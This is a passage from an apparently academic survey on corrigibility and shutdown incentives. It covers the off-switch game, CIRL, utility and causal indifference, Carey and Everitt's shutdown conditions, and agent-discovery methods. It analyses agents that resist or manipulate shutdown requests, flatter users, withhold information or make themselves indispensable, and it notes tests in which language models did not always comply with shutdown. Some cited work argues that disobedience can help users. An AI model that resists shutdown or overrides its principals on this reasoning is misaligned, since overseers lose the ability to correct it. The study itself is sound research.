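| 50% | 0.30 | 0 |

If the assistant is right about the user, overriding her mistakes gains her 0.10. If the true chance is instead 50%, she gets 0 when obedience would have given her $0.5 \times 0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.30$. A designer who thinks one of these two cases holds should therefore prefer the obedient assistant unless more than 75% sure that the assistant is right.

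More generally, if the user errs with probability $e < 1/2$, the assistant overrides shutdown requests whenever its initial belief that she wants to talk exceeds $1 - e$. This makes its obedience fragile. An assistant that took her to be right 95% of the time would obey her with the same 90% belief, but would stop obeying if that belief rose above 95%.

In a model with the assistant's beliefs, the best policy ignores the user's request. Changing the request would not change utility, so the assistant has no reason to influence it. The assistant's only ICIs are on her utility and on staying switched on, so it perversely passes the strict test, which the respectful, obedient assistant failed. It also has no response incentive on her request, so a principal would need the list of required responses from the section on grades to detect the problem.

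### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out exactly how uncertain a robot must be before it lets a human switch it off in a small game. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know exactly what that utility is. The paper responded to a debate about whether a machine would ever resist being switched off if nobody had programmed it to preserve itself.

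The robot is considering an action that is worth $U_a$ to the human. It can act at once, which bypasses her and yields $U_a$. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can tell her what it proposes to do and wait, in which case she either lets it go ahead, for $U_a$, or switches it off, for 0. Let $\pi^H(U_a)$ be the probability that she lets it go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between the value of waiting and the value of its best alternative:

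$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U_a)\, U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0\}$.

If the human is rational and knows what the action is worth to her, she allows it when $U_a$ is positive and stops it when $U_a$ is negative. Waiting therefore always yields the larger of $U_a$ and 0. Its average is at least as high as both the average of $U_a$ and 0, so $\Delta$ is never negative. If the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm, $\Delta$ is strictly positive and the robot waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never lowers a rational decision-maker's expected utility, because the robot learns from her choice whether the action is good.

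With the chatbot's numbers, the action in this game is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Acting at once then has an expected value of 0.8, and waiting for a rational human has an expected value of 0.9. The robot has an incentive of 0.1 to leave its off switch alone, even though it is fairly confident that she would approve.

This result depends on the human's choice being connected to the value of the action. If lightning were as likely to switch the robot off before a good action as before a bad one, waiting would only risk losing the 0.8. The robot with the coffee had reason to cover its switch because the cover protected it against accidents. If its owner sometimes pressed the switch because she saw the robot about to drop the cup, the cover would also block useful corrections.

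The incentive to wait grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the action looks more clearly good or bad. Suppose the robot's belief about $U_a$ is normally distributed with mean 1. Waiting for a rational human then gains about 0.08 over acting at once if the standard deviation is 1, and about 0.40 if it is 2. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the gain is less than 0.01. A robot that is certain about $U_a$ gains nothing by waiting, and it will bypass a human who might choose wrongly.

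Human mistakes can reverse the result for an uncertain robot too. If the human in the chatbot version chooses wrongly 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.7, while acting at once is still worth 0.8. She prevents an expected harm of $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$ but blocks an expected benefit of $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, so $\Delta$ is −0.10 and the robot bypasses her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think bypassing the human is always a fault. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

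It also matters what kind of mistakes the robot expects. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human errs mostly when little is at stake:

$\pi^H(U_a) = \dfrac{1}{1 + \exp(-U_a/\beta)}$,

where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. A human who errs 20% of the time when the stakes are 1 has a $\beta$ of about 0.72. According to this formula, she would err only about once in a million times if the stakes were 10. The robot would then get almost 9 by waiting and 8 by acting at once, so it would wait. But if her error rate stayed at 20%, it would get 7 by waiting and would bypass her when it mattered most. The formula is a convenient assumption, and people surely make some of their mistakes about important things.

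*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both the normal distribution and this formula, on the grounds that neither is usually realistic. It derives the robot's choice for any belief about $U_a$ and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

A rational human may also lack information, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies this kind of problem. Suppose a warning light indicates that an action is probably harmful, so the human would switch the robot off. The robot can see that the light is faulty and that the action is worth 1. If it can't explain this to her, it gets 1 by acting and 0 by waiting, so it bypasses her, although both are rational and want the same thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the reverse case, in which a robot that knows her utility function exactly lacks some fact that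 she has, and so might choose an action she knows to be disastrous.

### Learning the goal from the user

The off-switch game follows the pattern of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, which the same researchers had introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A CIRL game has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

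$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$.

The reward depends on the state $s$, the two players' actions, and a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the human wants. Only she can observe $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and learns more by watching what she does. The robot therefore shares her utility in the sense of this section, but has to find out what it is.

The original method for solving these games was impractical for all but small problems, because the number of actions to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible values of $\theta$. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows $\theta$. The new method also works for humans who aren't perfectly rational. It made larger games solvable,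 and in these the human chose actions that taught the robot what she wanted, and the robot interpreted them as teaching.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a series of orders, learns from them, and decides each time whether to obey. They prove that the best policy is to choose the action with the highest expected reward given all the orders so far. This policy never does worse on average than blind obedience, and it amounts to blind obedience only if the human is rational. When she isn't, a robot that sometimes disobeys can serve her better than one that always obeys. Given enough orders, the robot learns her preferences and follows an order only when it is optimal. Milli and colleagues therefore see some disobedience as a benefit of the approach. In our example, it is worth 0.10 to the user when the assistant's beliefs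 are correct.

The simulations also included robots with the wrong model of her preferences. A robot that considered irrelevant features of each action obeyed more often than it should have, but still did better in the long run than a blindly obedient one. A robot that ignored a feature she cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than if it had followed every order. Suppose a robot driver knows only that its passenger likes fast and cheap journeys, and she asks for a slow, expensive route because it passes the sea. None of the preferences the robot can consider would explain her order, so it concludes that she has made a mistake and takes the motorway.

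One remedy uses a simpler way of learning, in which the robot acts on whichever preferences would make her orders most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot follows her first order as long as some preferences in its model would make that order the best one. They therefore have it obey for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and check what proportion of these it would have followed if each had been the first. If the proportion is well below 100%, her orders don't fit its model, and it keeps obeying. The robot with this check did better than the unmodified robot when features were missing and equally well when none were. Another advantage of the simpler way of learning is that the robot chooses the same actions even if it misjudges how often she makes mistakes.

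Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a shutdown instruction is most useful when the robot's model is wrong, which is when the theorems stop applying. In his example, a safe plan is worth 1. A risky plan is worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and scores the risky plan at $2 + 52\theta$. This robot expects 2 or 54 from the risky plan, so it always prefers that plan to the safe one.

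In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, which contributes $0.05 \times (-50) = -2.5$ to the human's expected utility. She never gets more than 2 in the other cases, so her expected utility is negative whatever orders she gives. Letting her ask for a shutdown halfway through the risky plan doesn't help, since the faulty robot sees no reason to give up 54. It may have learned from her orders that $\theta$ is 1, but it is wrong about what that implies.

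Carey compares this robot with one that must shut down when she tells it to, whatever it has calculated. She can order the safe plan, then tell the robot to shut down if it starts on the risky one. She gets 1 from the 90% of robots that work and 0 from the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where it won't receive the shutdown instruction, it takes that route, and her expected utility is negative again. He concludes that a robot's obedience should depend on as little as possible being correct, such as one small module that its designers have checked, rather than an entire reward function and prior.

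*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes Milli and colleagues as disagreeing with Carey about whether it is a feature or a bug that the robot treats shutdown as mere evidence. The disagreement is partly about how good the robot's model will be. In the chatbot example, the designer needed to be more than 75% sure of the assistant's beliefs before she let it overrule the user. Carey's example requires much more confidence because a mistake lowers utility by 50. Milli and colleagues come close to his position for the near future, advising designers to make sure robots err on the side of obedience.

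Carey and Everitt later identified conditions under which a CIRL assistant shuts down whenever its user would be better off if it did. It must know her values from what it has observed, know everything else she bases her request on, and be able to shut itself down. She must also never ask for a shutdown she doesn't need. These conditions exclude most of the cases in this section, including the user who errs 20% of the time.

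They also constructed an example in which the assistant manipulates the user because it is sure that it can undo the effect. She has one of three preferences, and the assistant has to choose the matching action. In one version, manipulation shifts her report to the next preference in a fixed cycle, and in the other it leaves her report unchanged. In both versions, an assistant that knew how she would react would do slightly better by manipulating her and correcting for any shift than by leaving her alone. But if it expects the wrong reaction, her utility is −2/3. An assistant that leaves her alone and follows her report gives her a utility of 2/3 in both versions, without needing to know how manipulation would affect her.

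A more recent result suggests that the difficulty may come from combining everything into a single utility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards and can shut themselves down or rewrite their own reward. It proves that no single reward function makes such agents meet five standard requirements for accepting correction in every environment where they have these options. Part of the difficulty comes from agents that, unlike the repaired diamond robot, value the rewritten reward. The paper proposes giving the agent several reward functions in order of priority, with the reward for its task last.

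For the chatbot, a higher-ranked reward for not manipulating the user would settle the choice between the two optimal policies. Another higher-ranked reward, for obeying her, would prevent the assistant from overriding her requests. She would then get 0.30 instead of 0 if its beliefs about her were wrong, and 0.70 instead of 0.80 if they were right.

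## Why removing the incentive to influence an instruction is not enough

One remedy in the previous section was to penalize the assistant for manipulating its user. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue against relying on such penalties. An agent that would gain by misleading its programmers still has a reason to look for ways to do it that the penalty's definition of deception misses. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread with a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that has nothing to gain from misleading anybody.

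An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction. It lets its programmers alter it or switch it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and any agents it creates are corrigible too. Researchers have mostly studied a small version of this problem, in which the only correction is an instruction to shut down. An obvious first step is to remove the agent's ICI on that instruction.

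### Paying the agent to be indifferent

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a guard with a finger on a detonator. The AI has a reason to take control of the detonator before it does anything the guard would object to. If the AI didn't care whether the explosives went off, it would have no such reason.

To make it indifferent, Armstrong adjusts its utility function. Let $X$ be a chance event that is 1 if it triggers the explosives and 0 if it doesn't. For any history leading up to $X$, let $u_1$ and $u_0$ be the AI's average utility in the worlds where $X$ is 1 and where it is 0. In the worlds where $X$ is 1, we replace the utility $u$ with

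$v = u - u_1 + u_0$.

The average of $v$ in those worlds is $u_1 - u_1 + u_0 = u_0$, the same as in the others. The AI therefore expects the same utility however likely the explosion is.

Soares and colleagues apply the idea to a shutdown button. Suppose a chatbot scores 10 for a full conversation, and its user asks it to shut down half the time. The chatbot can discourage her, which lowers the chance of a request to 10%, or provoke her, which raises it to 90%. Either action lowers its score by 1 if the conversation continues. Once she has asked, it scores 0 for shutting down and −100 for carrying on, so it always obeys. The table shows its expected score with no bonus, with a fixed bonus of 20 whenever she asks, and with a bonus equal to what it would have scored had the conversation continued.

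| What the chatbot does first | Chance of a request | No payment | Payment of 20 | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 50% | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Discourages her | 10% | 8.1 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Provokes her | 90% | 0.9 | 18.9 | 9 |

The chatbot discourages her when there is no payment and provokes her when the payment is 20. Soares and colleagues worry that an agent with an incentive to have the button pressed might do harm on purpose to get its programmers to press it. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends agents that aim at their own shutdown and considers this problem "not so serious", because an agent with access to its own off-button would press it. If the agent did so after working out how to escape control, this would warn its designers that it had dangerous capabilities.

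A fixed payment of 10 would also give the right result here. But if the chatbot found a subject that could raise its score for a conversation to 30, or 29 after discouraging her, a payment of 10 would be too low. Leaving her alone would be worth $15 + 5 = 20$ and discouraging her would be worth $26.1 + 1 = 27.1$. The payment therefore has to change with the agent's prospects. Let $U_N$ be the agent's normal utility, $U_S$ its utility after a shutdown request, and $a$ its first action. If the user asks for a shutdown, the agent receives $U_S + f(a)$, where

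$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no request};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{request};\, a]$.

On average, the second term cancels $U_S$, so the agent's expected utility is $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no request};\, a]$ whether or not she asks. The compensation doesn't depend on what the agent does after the request, so it doesn't weaken the incentive to obey.

Compensation removes the ICI on the user's request. Without compensation, the chatbot discourages her and expects a score of 8.1. If it discouraged her but she still made the request she would have made if left alone, it would expect $0.5 \times 9 = 4.5$, so there is an ICI on the request. With compensation, the chatbot leaves her alone and scores 10 whatever she asks, so changing her request would make no difference to its score.

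### What the payment leaves out

Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets three requirements for a switch of this kind. The AI should have no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the switch, no incentive to cause anyone to press it, and an incentive to keep it working even if the AI can modify itself. The compensated chatbot meets the first two requirements in the example above, but the compensation gives it no incentive to keep the switch working.

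Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is about to start a construction project and has to write the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose the project is worth 10, and programming the machinery to stop on request would reduce that to 9.99. If the machinery kept running after a shutdown request, $U_S$ would be −1,000, but the compensation cancels this penalty. For machinery that ignores the request, the compensation is $10 - (-1{,}000) = 1{,}010$, so the agent still gets 10 if someone asks it to stop. With machinery that obeys, it gets 9.99. The agent therefore leaves out the extra code, and it would do the same however large the penalty was.

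The same calculation applies to equipment the agent needs only for shutting down, and to anything it might tell its overseer to help her decide. It will not give up any $U_N$ for either. Before the request, it behaves exactly like an agent that maximizes $U_N$ and is certain nobody will ask it to stop.

Acting on that false certainty can also bring the ICI back. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. It can instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average utility without a press is 10. The agent receives this average as compensation after tails, which raises its expected utility to 10. It therefore builds the arm, as if committing to press the button after tails could prevent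 the coin from landing tails.

Carey and Everitt describe indifference methods as removing the ICI on the instruction, but this agent has one by the definition used here. If it built the arm and the button stayed up regardless, it would expect 5 instead of 10. The payment removes the ICI only if the agent can't make the instruction depend on how well things are going. Armstrong's original version recommends tying the explosives to an event whose probability nobody can change, such as a quantum measurement, but the probability of a user's request can be changed.

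### Imagining that the instruction comes from outside

Soares and colleagues suggested that reasoning about interventions might cure the problem with the coin, since the fault lies in conditioning on the button staying up. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, examines a method that does this. Somebody secretly rolls a die that almost always has no effect. Very rarely, a hidden mechanism holds the button up whatever anyone does to it, and equally rarely, another mechanism pushes it down. The agent cares only about these two rare cases. With equal weights, it maximizes

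$\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid do(\text{no press})] + \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid do(\text{press})]$.

The agent has no reason to press the button or guard it, because physical force on the button has no effect in the only cases that count toward the agent's score. Carey and Everitt call this causal indifference and note that it is a path-specific objective, like the one that fixed the recommender. The score excludes the path from the agent's first action to the instruction, so the diagram rules out an ICI on the instruction as it enters the score.

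The arm no longer adds anything to $U_N$, because the coin still lands heads half the time when the button is held up from outside. The construction agent now also writes the extra code. Obedient machinery scores $9.99 + 0$, while machinery that ignores the request scores $10 - 1{,}000$. The second term in each score gives the agent a reason to prepare for a shutdown, and nothing offsets the loss from being unprepared.

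Taylor finds two remaining faults, both caused by the agent ignoring nearly everything that is likely to happen. First, it accepts bad bets. Suppose people push the button 10% of the time. In the cases the agent cares about, the hidden mechanism makes the button go down, so the agent still puts the chance that somebody pushed it at 10%. Someone could offer the agent a bet, settled only if the button goes down, in which it wins 1 if nobody pushed the button and loses 5 if somebody did. The agent values this bet at $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ and accepts. But when a real button goes down, somebody has almost always pushed it, so the agent will almost always lose when the bet is settled.

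The second fault is more worrying. If people push the button and it stays up, they will try to stop the agent in some other way. The agent cares about the cases where the button is stuck, and it does worse in them if people intervene. So even after its incentive to influence the instruction is removed, it has an incentive to prevent the intervention, for instance by manipulating the people involved.

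Causal indifference also does nothing to keep the user informed. Carey and Everitt give an example in which both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate their user. We can construct a similar one with the chatbot. Suppose continuing is worth 1 to the user if she is enjoying the conversation and −4 if she isn't, with equal probability, and stopping is worth 0. Left alone, she asks for a shutdown exactly when she isn't enjoying it, which gives her an expected utility of 1/2. Flattery would raise the chatbot's score for a conversation from 10 to 10.1. It would also talk her out of asking half the times she would rather stop. Both kinds of indifferent chatbot flatter her, because 10.1 is more than 10 and neither puts any value on her requests being right. They obey every request she makes, and she gets

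$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-4) = -\tfrac{1}{2}$.

The chatbot isn't flattering her to avoid a shutdown. Her silence is a side effect, like the broken vase.

Carey and Everitt prove that indifference can be enough, but only under assumptions that exclude this example. For both methods, they assume that the indifferent agent leaves the human able and willing to ask for a shutdown whenever she needs one. For utility indifference, they also assume that the agent can still obey, whatever its first action. The agent in this example violates that assumption because it can't obey after building the disobedient machinery.

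### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt instead define what the agent and the human must do, whatever the agent's incentives are. Let $H = 0$ mean that the human requests shutdown, and $S = 0$ mean that the agent and any helpers it has created have shut down. $U$ is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level, and $i$ is the information she has when she decides what to ask. A policy $\pi$ is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions.

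- **Obedience.** If she asks for a shutdown, it happens: $P^\pi(S = 0 \mid do(H = 0)) = 1$.
- **Vigilance.** With probability 1, she asks whenever shutting down would be better for her, given what she knows: if $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U \mid i] < \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0} \mid i]$, then $H = 0$.
- **Caution.** Shutting down would not leave her worse off than neutral: $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

Vigilance is a property of the human, but the agent is responsible for ensuring it, because the agent's earlier actions affect what she knows and how she reacts. She is still vigilant if she asks for a shutdown more often than she needs to, or even if she always asks.

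Carey proves in his thesis that the three conditions together guarantee that her expected utility is at least 0. Consider any information $i$ that she might have.

1. Suppose shutting down would be better for her, given $i$. By vigilance she asks for it, and by obedience it happens. Her actual utility is then the utility of shutting down, so $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U \mid i] = \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0} \mid i]$.
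2. Suppose shutting down would not be better. Then $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U \mid i] \geq \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0} \mid i]$, because that is what "not better" means.

The inequality in step 2 therefore holds for every $i$. Forcing a shutdown later can't change what she knew beforehand, so we can average both sides over the same probabilities of $i$:

$\mathbb{E}^\pi[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$,

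where the last step is caution.

The proof uses each condition once, and the chatbot can harm its user if any of them is missing. The first three rows of the table use the values from the flattery example. In the last row, the chatbot has made itself indispensable, perhaps by becoming the only place where the user keeps her medical records. Continuing to use it now leaves her worse off by 2, but losing it would leave her worse off by 3.

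| Missing condition | What happens | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | It leaves her alone and obeys | 1/2 |
| Obedience | She asks when she should, and it carries on regardless | −3/2 |
| Vigilance | It obeys, but flattery stops her from asking half the times she should | −1/2 |
| Caution | It would obey, but she can't afford to ask | −2 |

The guarantee is modest because the agent can still withhold useful information. Suppose a plan is worth 1 to the principal with probability 0.9 and −4 with probability 0.1, and the agent knows which but doesn't tell her. The plan is worth 0.5 on average, so she is right, given what she knows, to let the agent continue. All three conditions hold if stopping is worth 0 to her. If the agent had told her what it knew, she could have stopped the bad plans and raised the average to 0.9. Carey and Everitt point out that the agent may also manipulate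 her about things other than shutdown if it does enough good to make up for it. Their example is an agent that cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power.

These conditions concern what the agent does, so we can check them without access to its internals and without assuming that it maximizes anything. Obedience is the easiest to test, because someone can give the instruction. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some language models did not always comply with shutdown instructions, though the instructions were sometimes ambiguous.

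Even an agent that obeys a shutdown instruction needs a definition of shutting down. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it is told to shut down with a building half built. Halting the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while taking the building down would keep parts of the agent running for days.

### If she changed her mind

An agent could also protect its user by working out when to shut down. Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever this would be better for the user given her information, whatever she asks for. If such an agent is also cautious, it guarantees her at least 0. The same proof applies because step 1 requires only that the shutdown happens. The manipulator in the previous section, which reversed its user's requests and then did the opposite, is shutdown aligned.

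To separate the manipulator from an agent that she controls, we can ask what would happen if she wanted something else. Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 that the reason to want corrigible agents is that they don't obstruct people whose goals differ from those the agent expected. Carey and Everitt formalize this by replacing the functions for her utility and her requests. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each of them,

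$\mathbb{E}^\pi[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}]$.

To pass this test, an agent must never leave its user worse off than she would be if it had shut down. The manipulator fails in the earlier case where its user comes to value only being obeyed.

Michael Dennis had conjectured that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive, and Carey and Everitt prove a version of this. They show that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change in the principal's goals that preserves vigilance. They need the restriction because new goals might also make the principal less attentive, and the agent can't be expected to allow for that.

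In one direction, the proof repeats the argument above without its last step. An obedient agent shuts down on request whatever the user's reasons for asking, so changing her utility doesn't make it less obedient. In the other direction, suppose the agent would ignore a request in some situation. We can then choose a user who asks for a shutdown in exactly that situation and suffers an enormous loss if the agent ignores her. If vigilance sometimes fails, we can likewise choose a utility function that makes those failures as harmful as we like. This is why the definition requires a probability of 1.

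Non-obstruction doesn't require caution, because its baseline is the utility she would get from a shutdown, not 0. The chatbot that holds her medical records is non-obstructive, since her utility is −2 with it and −3 if it shuts down. So a principal who checks only whether she would gain by switching her agent off could miss that it has made her dependent on it.

The two kinds of agent behave more alike when the agent is unsure what the human wants. Carey and Everitt consider a cautious, shutdown-aligned agent that controls its own shutdown and doesn't always shut down. They show that if the agent can never rule out that she needs a shutdown when she has asked for one or has failed to be vigilant, it must rely on her requests. To be safe, it then has to keep her vigilant and obey every request she might actually make. This resembles the off-switch game, where the robot's uncertainty about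 an action gives it a reason to wait for the human.

### Incentives that the agent needs

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes any reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution, and that finds a policy meeting all three constraints if one exists. But vigilance and caution are defined using the human's true utility function, and a designer who could write that down would have much less need for a shutdown instruction. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan before the human decides, and interpretability tools could help detect lies. Impact measures could help with caution by making the agent prefer actions that are easy to reverse. Nobody has shown that these approximations come close enough to ensure safety, and the theorem on non-obstruction does not allow for occasional failures.

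The incentive criteria are a poor substitute for these conditions. Suppose a principal adds her request to the variables on which her agent must have no ICI. She would wrongly accept the flattering chatbot, which leaves her with −1/2, and wrongly reject the respectful assistant from the previous section, which has this ICI.

The flattering chatbot even has a response incentive on the principal's shutdown request, since every optimal policy shuts down when she asks and carries on when she doesn't. But it has no reason to help her ask at the right time. An agent designed to value her making a well-informed request would have that reason, and would usually have an ICI on what she knows. A deceptive adviser has the same ICI, so the principal can't treat the presence or absence of this ICI as a sign of safety. She has to find out whether the agent's influence leaves her better able to judge when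 to stop it.

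## One learning system drawn as two different agents

So far, we have reached every verdict by assuming that the diagram was correct. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned this assumption with an example of a learning system that seems to have two reasonable diagrams, only one of which shows an incentive to influence the world.

In Carey's version of the example, the system is a Q-learner. It keeps a table that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each state, updates the estimates as rewards come in, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose our recommender works this way. As before, apolitical posts get 4 clicks. Political posts polarise the user and get 6 clicks, but would get only 3 if her opinion stayed the same. After enough trials, the table estimates 4 clicks for apolitical posts and 6 for political ones, so the recommender shows political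 posts.

In the first diagram, the reward diagram, the agent is the whole system and its utility is the number of clicks. The user's earlier opinion has an arrow into the posts, because the system knows that opinion when it chooses them. The earlier opinion and the posts both have arrows into her later opinion, and the posts and the later opinion both have arrows into clicks. The path posts → later opinion → clicks permits an ICI on her later opinion, and we have already seen that one exists with these numbers.

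In the table diagram, the agent is only the part of the program that picks the largest estimate. Its utility is the table entry for the posts it picks. The earlier opinion and the posts have arrows into this entry, because together they determine which entry the program looks up. All the arrows of the reward diagram remain, but clicks are now an ordinary chance node. The later opinion and the clicks have no arrows into the table entry, because they come after the program has looked it up. The criterion therefore rules out an ICI on the later opinion. If the user saw political posts and her opinion didn't change, the entry would still be 6.

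Suppose the principal cares only about clicks. The table shows how the two diagrams compare if we treat the table entry as the number of clicks it estimates.

| Question | Reward diagram | Table diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Does it pass the incentive test on the strict reading? | No | Yes |
| Does it pass on the loose reading? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it pass if the principal forbids an ICI on opinions? | No | Yes |
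| Is there an impact incentive on opinions, compared with apolitical posts? | Yes | Yes |

The system shows the same posts to the same users in both columns, so a designer could get a clean verdict by redrawing the diagram without changing the code. The proof behind the criterion is valid for both diagrams, but in the table diagram it covers only the step that picks the largest entry, not how the entry for political posts came to be 6. As Carey says, the influence on the later state may still be finely tuned to the system's objective. The impact incentive doesn't depend on which of these diagrams is used, since it requires only that the decision affects both the opinion and some utility node.

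### Finding the agent by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes settling such disputes by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If the cheese were usually on the left, or if the mouse usually slipped, a mouse that had learned of the change would go left instead.

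To record this, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a second node, its mechanism, which stands for the rule that produces the variable. The mechanism of the mouse's position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism of the mouse's decision is its policy. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and gives the system time to adapt. If the policy changes, she draws an arrow to it from the mechanism she changed.

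She then has to separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. She makes finding the cheese independent of the mouse's position and changes the ice again. The mouse no longer adapts, so it cared about its position only as a means. Finding the cheese has no downstream effects to cut off in this way, so the mouse's adaptation to where the cheese is can't be stopped, which identifies finding the cheese as its utility. Finally, she checks that the mouse stops adapting when its decision has no effects, which identifies the decision. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that only decisions adapt for the sake of their downstream effects.

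Suppose political posts stop polarising people and the Q-learner retrains. Its table entry for political posts falls to 3, and it switches to apolitical posts. Its policy therefore depends on how posts affect opinions, which the table diagram doesn't show. The mechanism of opinion affects the contents of the table, which in turn determine the choice of posts.

Kenton and colleagues found the same gap in the earlier repair that rewarded a recommender for predicted clicks. That repair fails if the predictions come from records of users whom the posts have already changed. The faulty version has the same diagram as the sound one, but its prediction rule depends on how users react to posts. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the incentive criteria are reliable only when no mechanism other than a policy responds to other mechanisms. The table diagram fails this condition, because the table is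 a learned function that would have differed if users had been different.

They discuss Christiano's objection in a related design, where an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates the reward for each action. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent shows no ICI on the state or the reward. Their procedure identifies two agents: an actor whose objective is a high estimate from the critic, and a critic whose objective is an estimate that matches the reward. The single-agent definition of an ICI doesn't apply to the two-agent diagram, so they call for a new definition that captures the agents' combined influence. They also accept a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic and has one agent choosing actions for reward. That diagram does show an ICI on the state and the reward.

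Carey replies that the procedure still depends on which variables we regard as mechanisms. If we study a finished copy of the Q-learner whose table no longer changes, then changing how users react has no effect on the table, and the table diagram passes the check. Kenton and colleagues accept a similar dependence. By their definition, a thermostat on the wall isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if its heater started to cool the room, but the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. They also usually count a reinforcement learner's training as part of the agent and deny that the frozen result is an agent by itself. A principal who worries about manipulation should probably include the training, since it produced the preference for political posts.

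The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues point out that if she leaves out a utility node, the procedure labels its parents as utilities. If she left clicks out of the model of our recommender, she could therefore conclude that it values polarised users for their own sake. The procedure also treats two agents with the same utility as one, so it can't distinguish the human from the assistant in the CIRL games described earlier.

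### Diagrams that fit the same data

Even when everyone agrees on the variables and on who the agent is, records of the system's behaviour may not determine the arrows. Carey gives two models with a decision $D$, which is 0 or 1, and a variable $W$ that copies it. The utility is $U = W + D$ in one model and $U = 2D$ in the other.

Suppose a recommender's political posts polarise the user and earn two clicks. In one model, the posts earn one click directly and the other through polarisation. In a second model, they earn both clicks directly. Whatever policy the recommender follows, the two models give the same probability to every combination of posts, opinions and clicks. But if we show political posts and keep the user from becoming polarised, clicks fall from 2 to 1 in the first model and stay at 2 in the second. The recommender therefore has an ICI on the user's opinion only in the first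 model. To find out which model is right, someone has to change users' opinions without changing the posts.

Response incentives have the same problem. In the grade predictor's diagram, an arrow runs from race to the school an applicant attends. If we reverse this arrow, the diagram still fits the proportions of each group at each school, but race no longer has a path to the predicted grade, so the response incentive on race disappears. Nobody would draw the arrow that way, because attending a school doesn't change a person's race, but the error would be harder to notice with less familiar variables. Some older work on influence diagrams accepts both diagrams in each pair as causal, because it requires a diagram to be correct only about the effects of decisions.

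### Several decisions

The definitions so far cover a single decision. When there are several, we can fix the policies for all but one, as Everitt and colleagues note, but an incentive may then depend on the policies we choose for the others.

Carey illustrates this with a lock that has two dials, numbered 0 to 9, and opens only when both are set to 9. The agent sets the first dial and then the second, and gets a utility of 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. If it sets the first dial to 9, it has an ICI on the position of the second, because any position except 9 would reduce its utility to 0. If it sets the first dial to 8, it has no ICI on the second, because the lock stays shut at every position.

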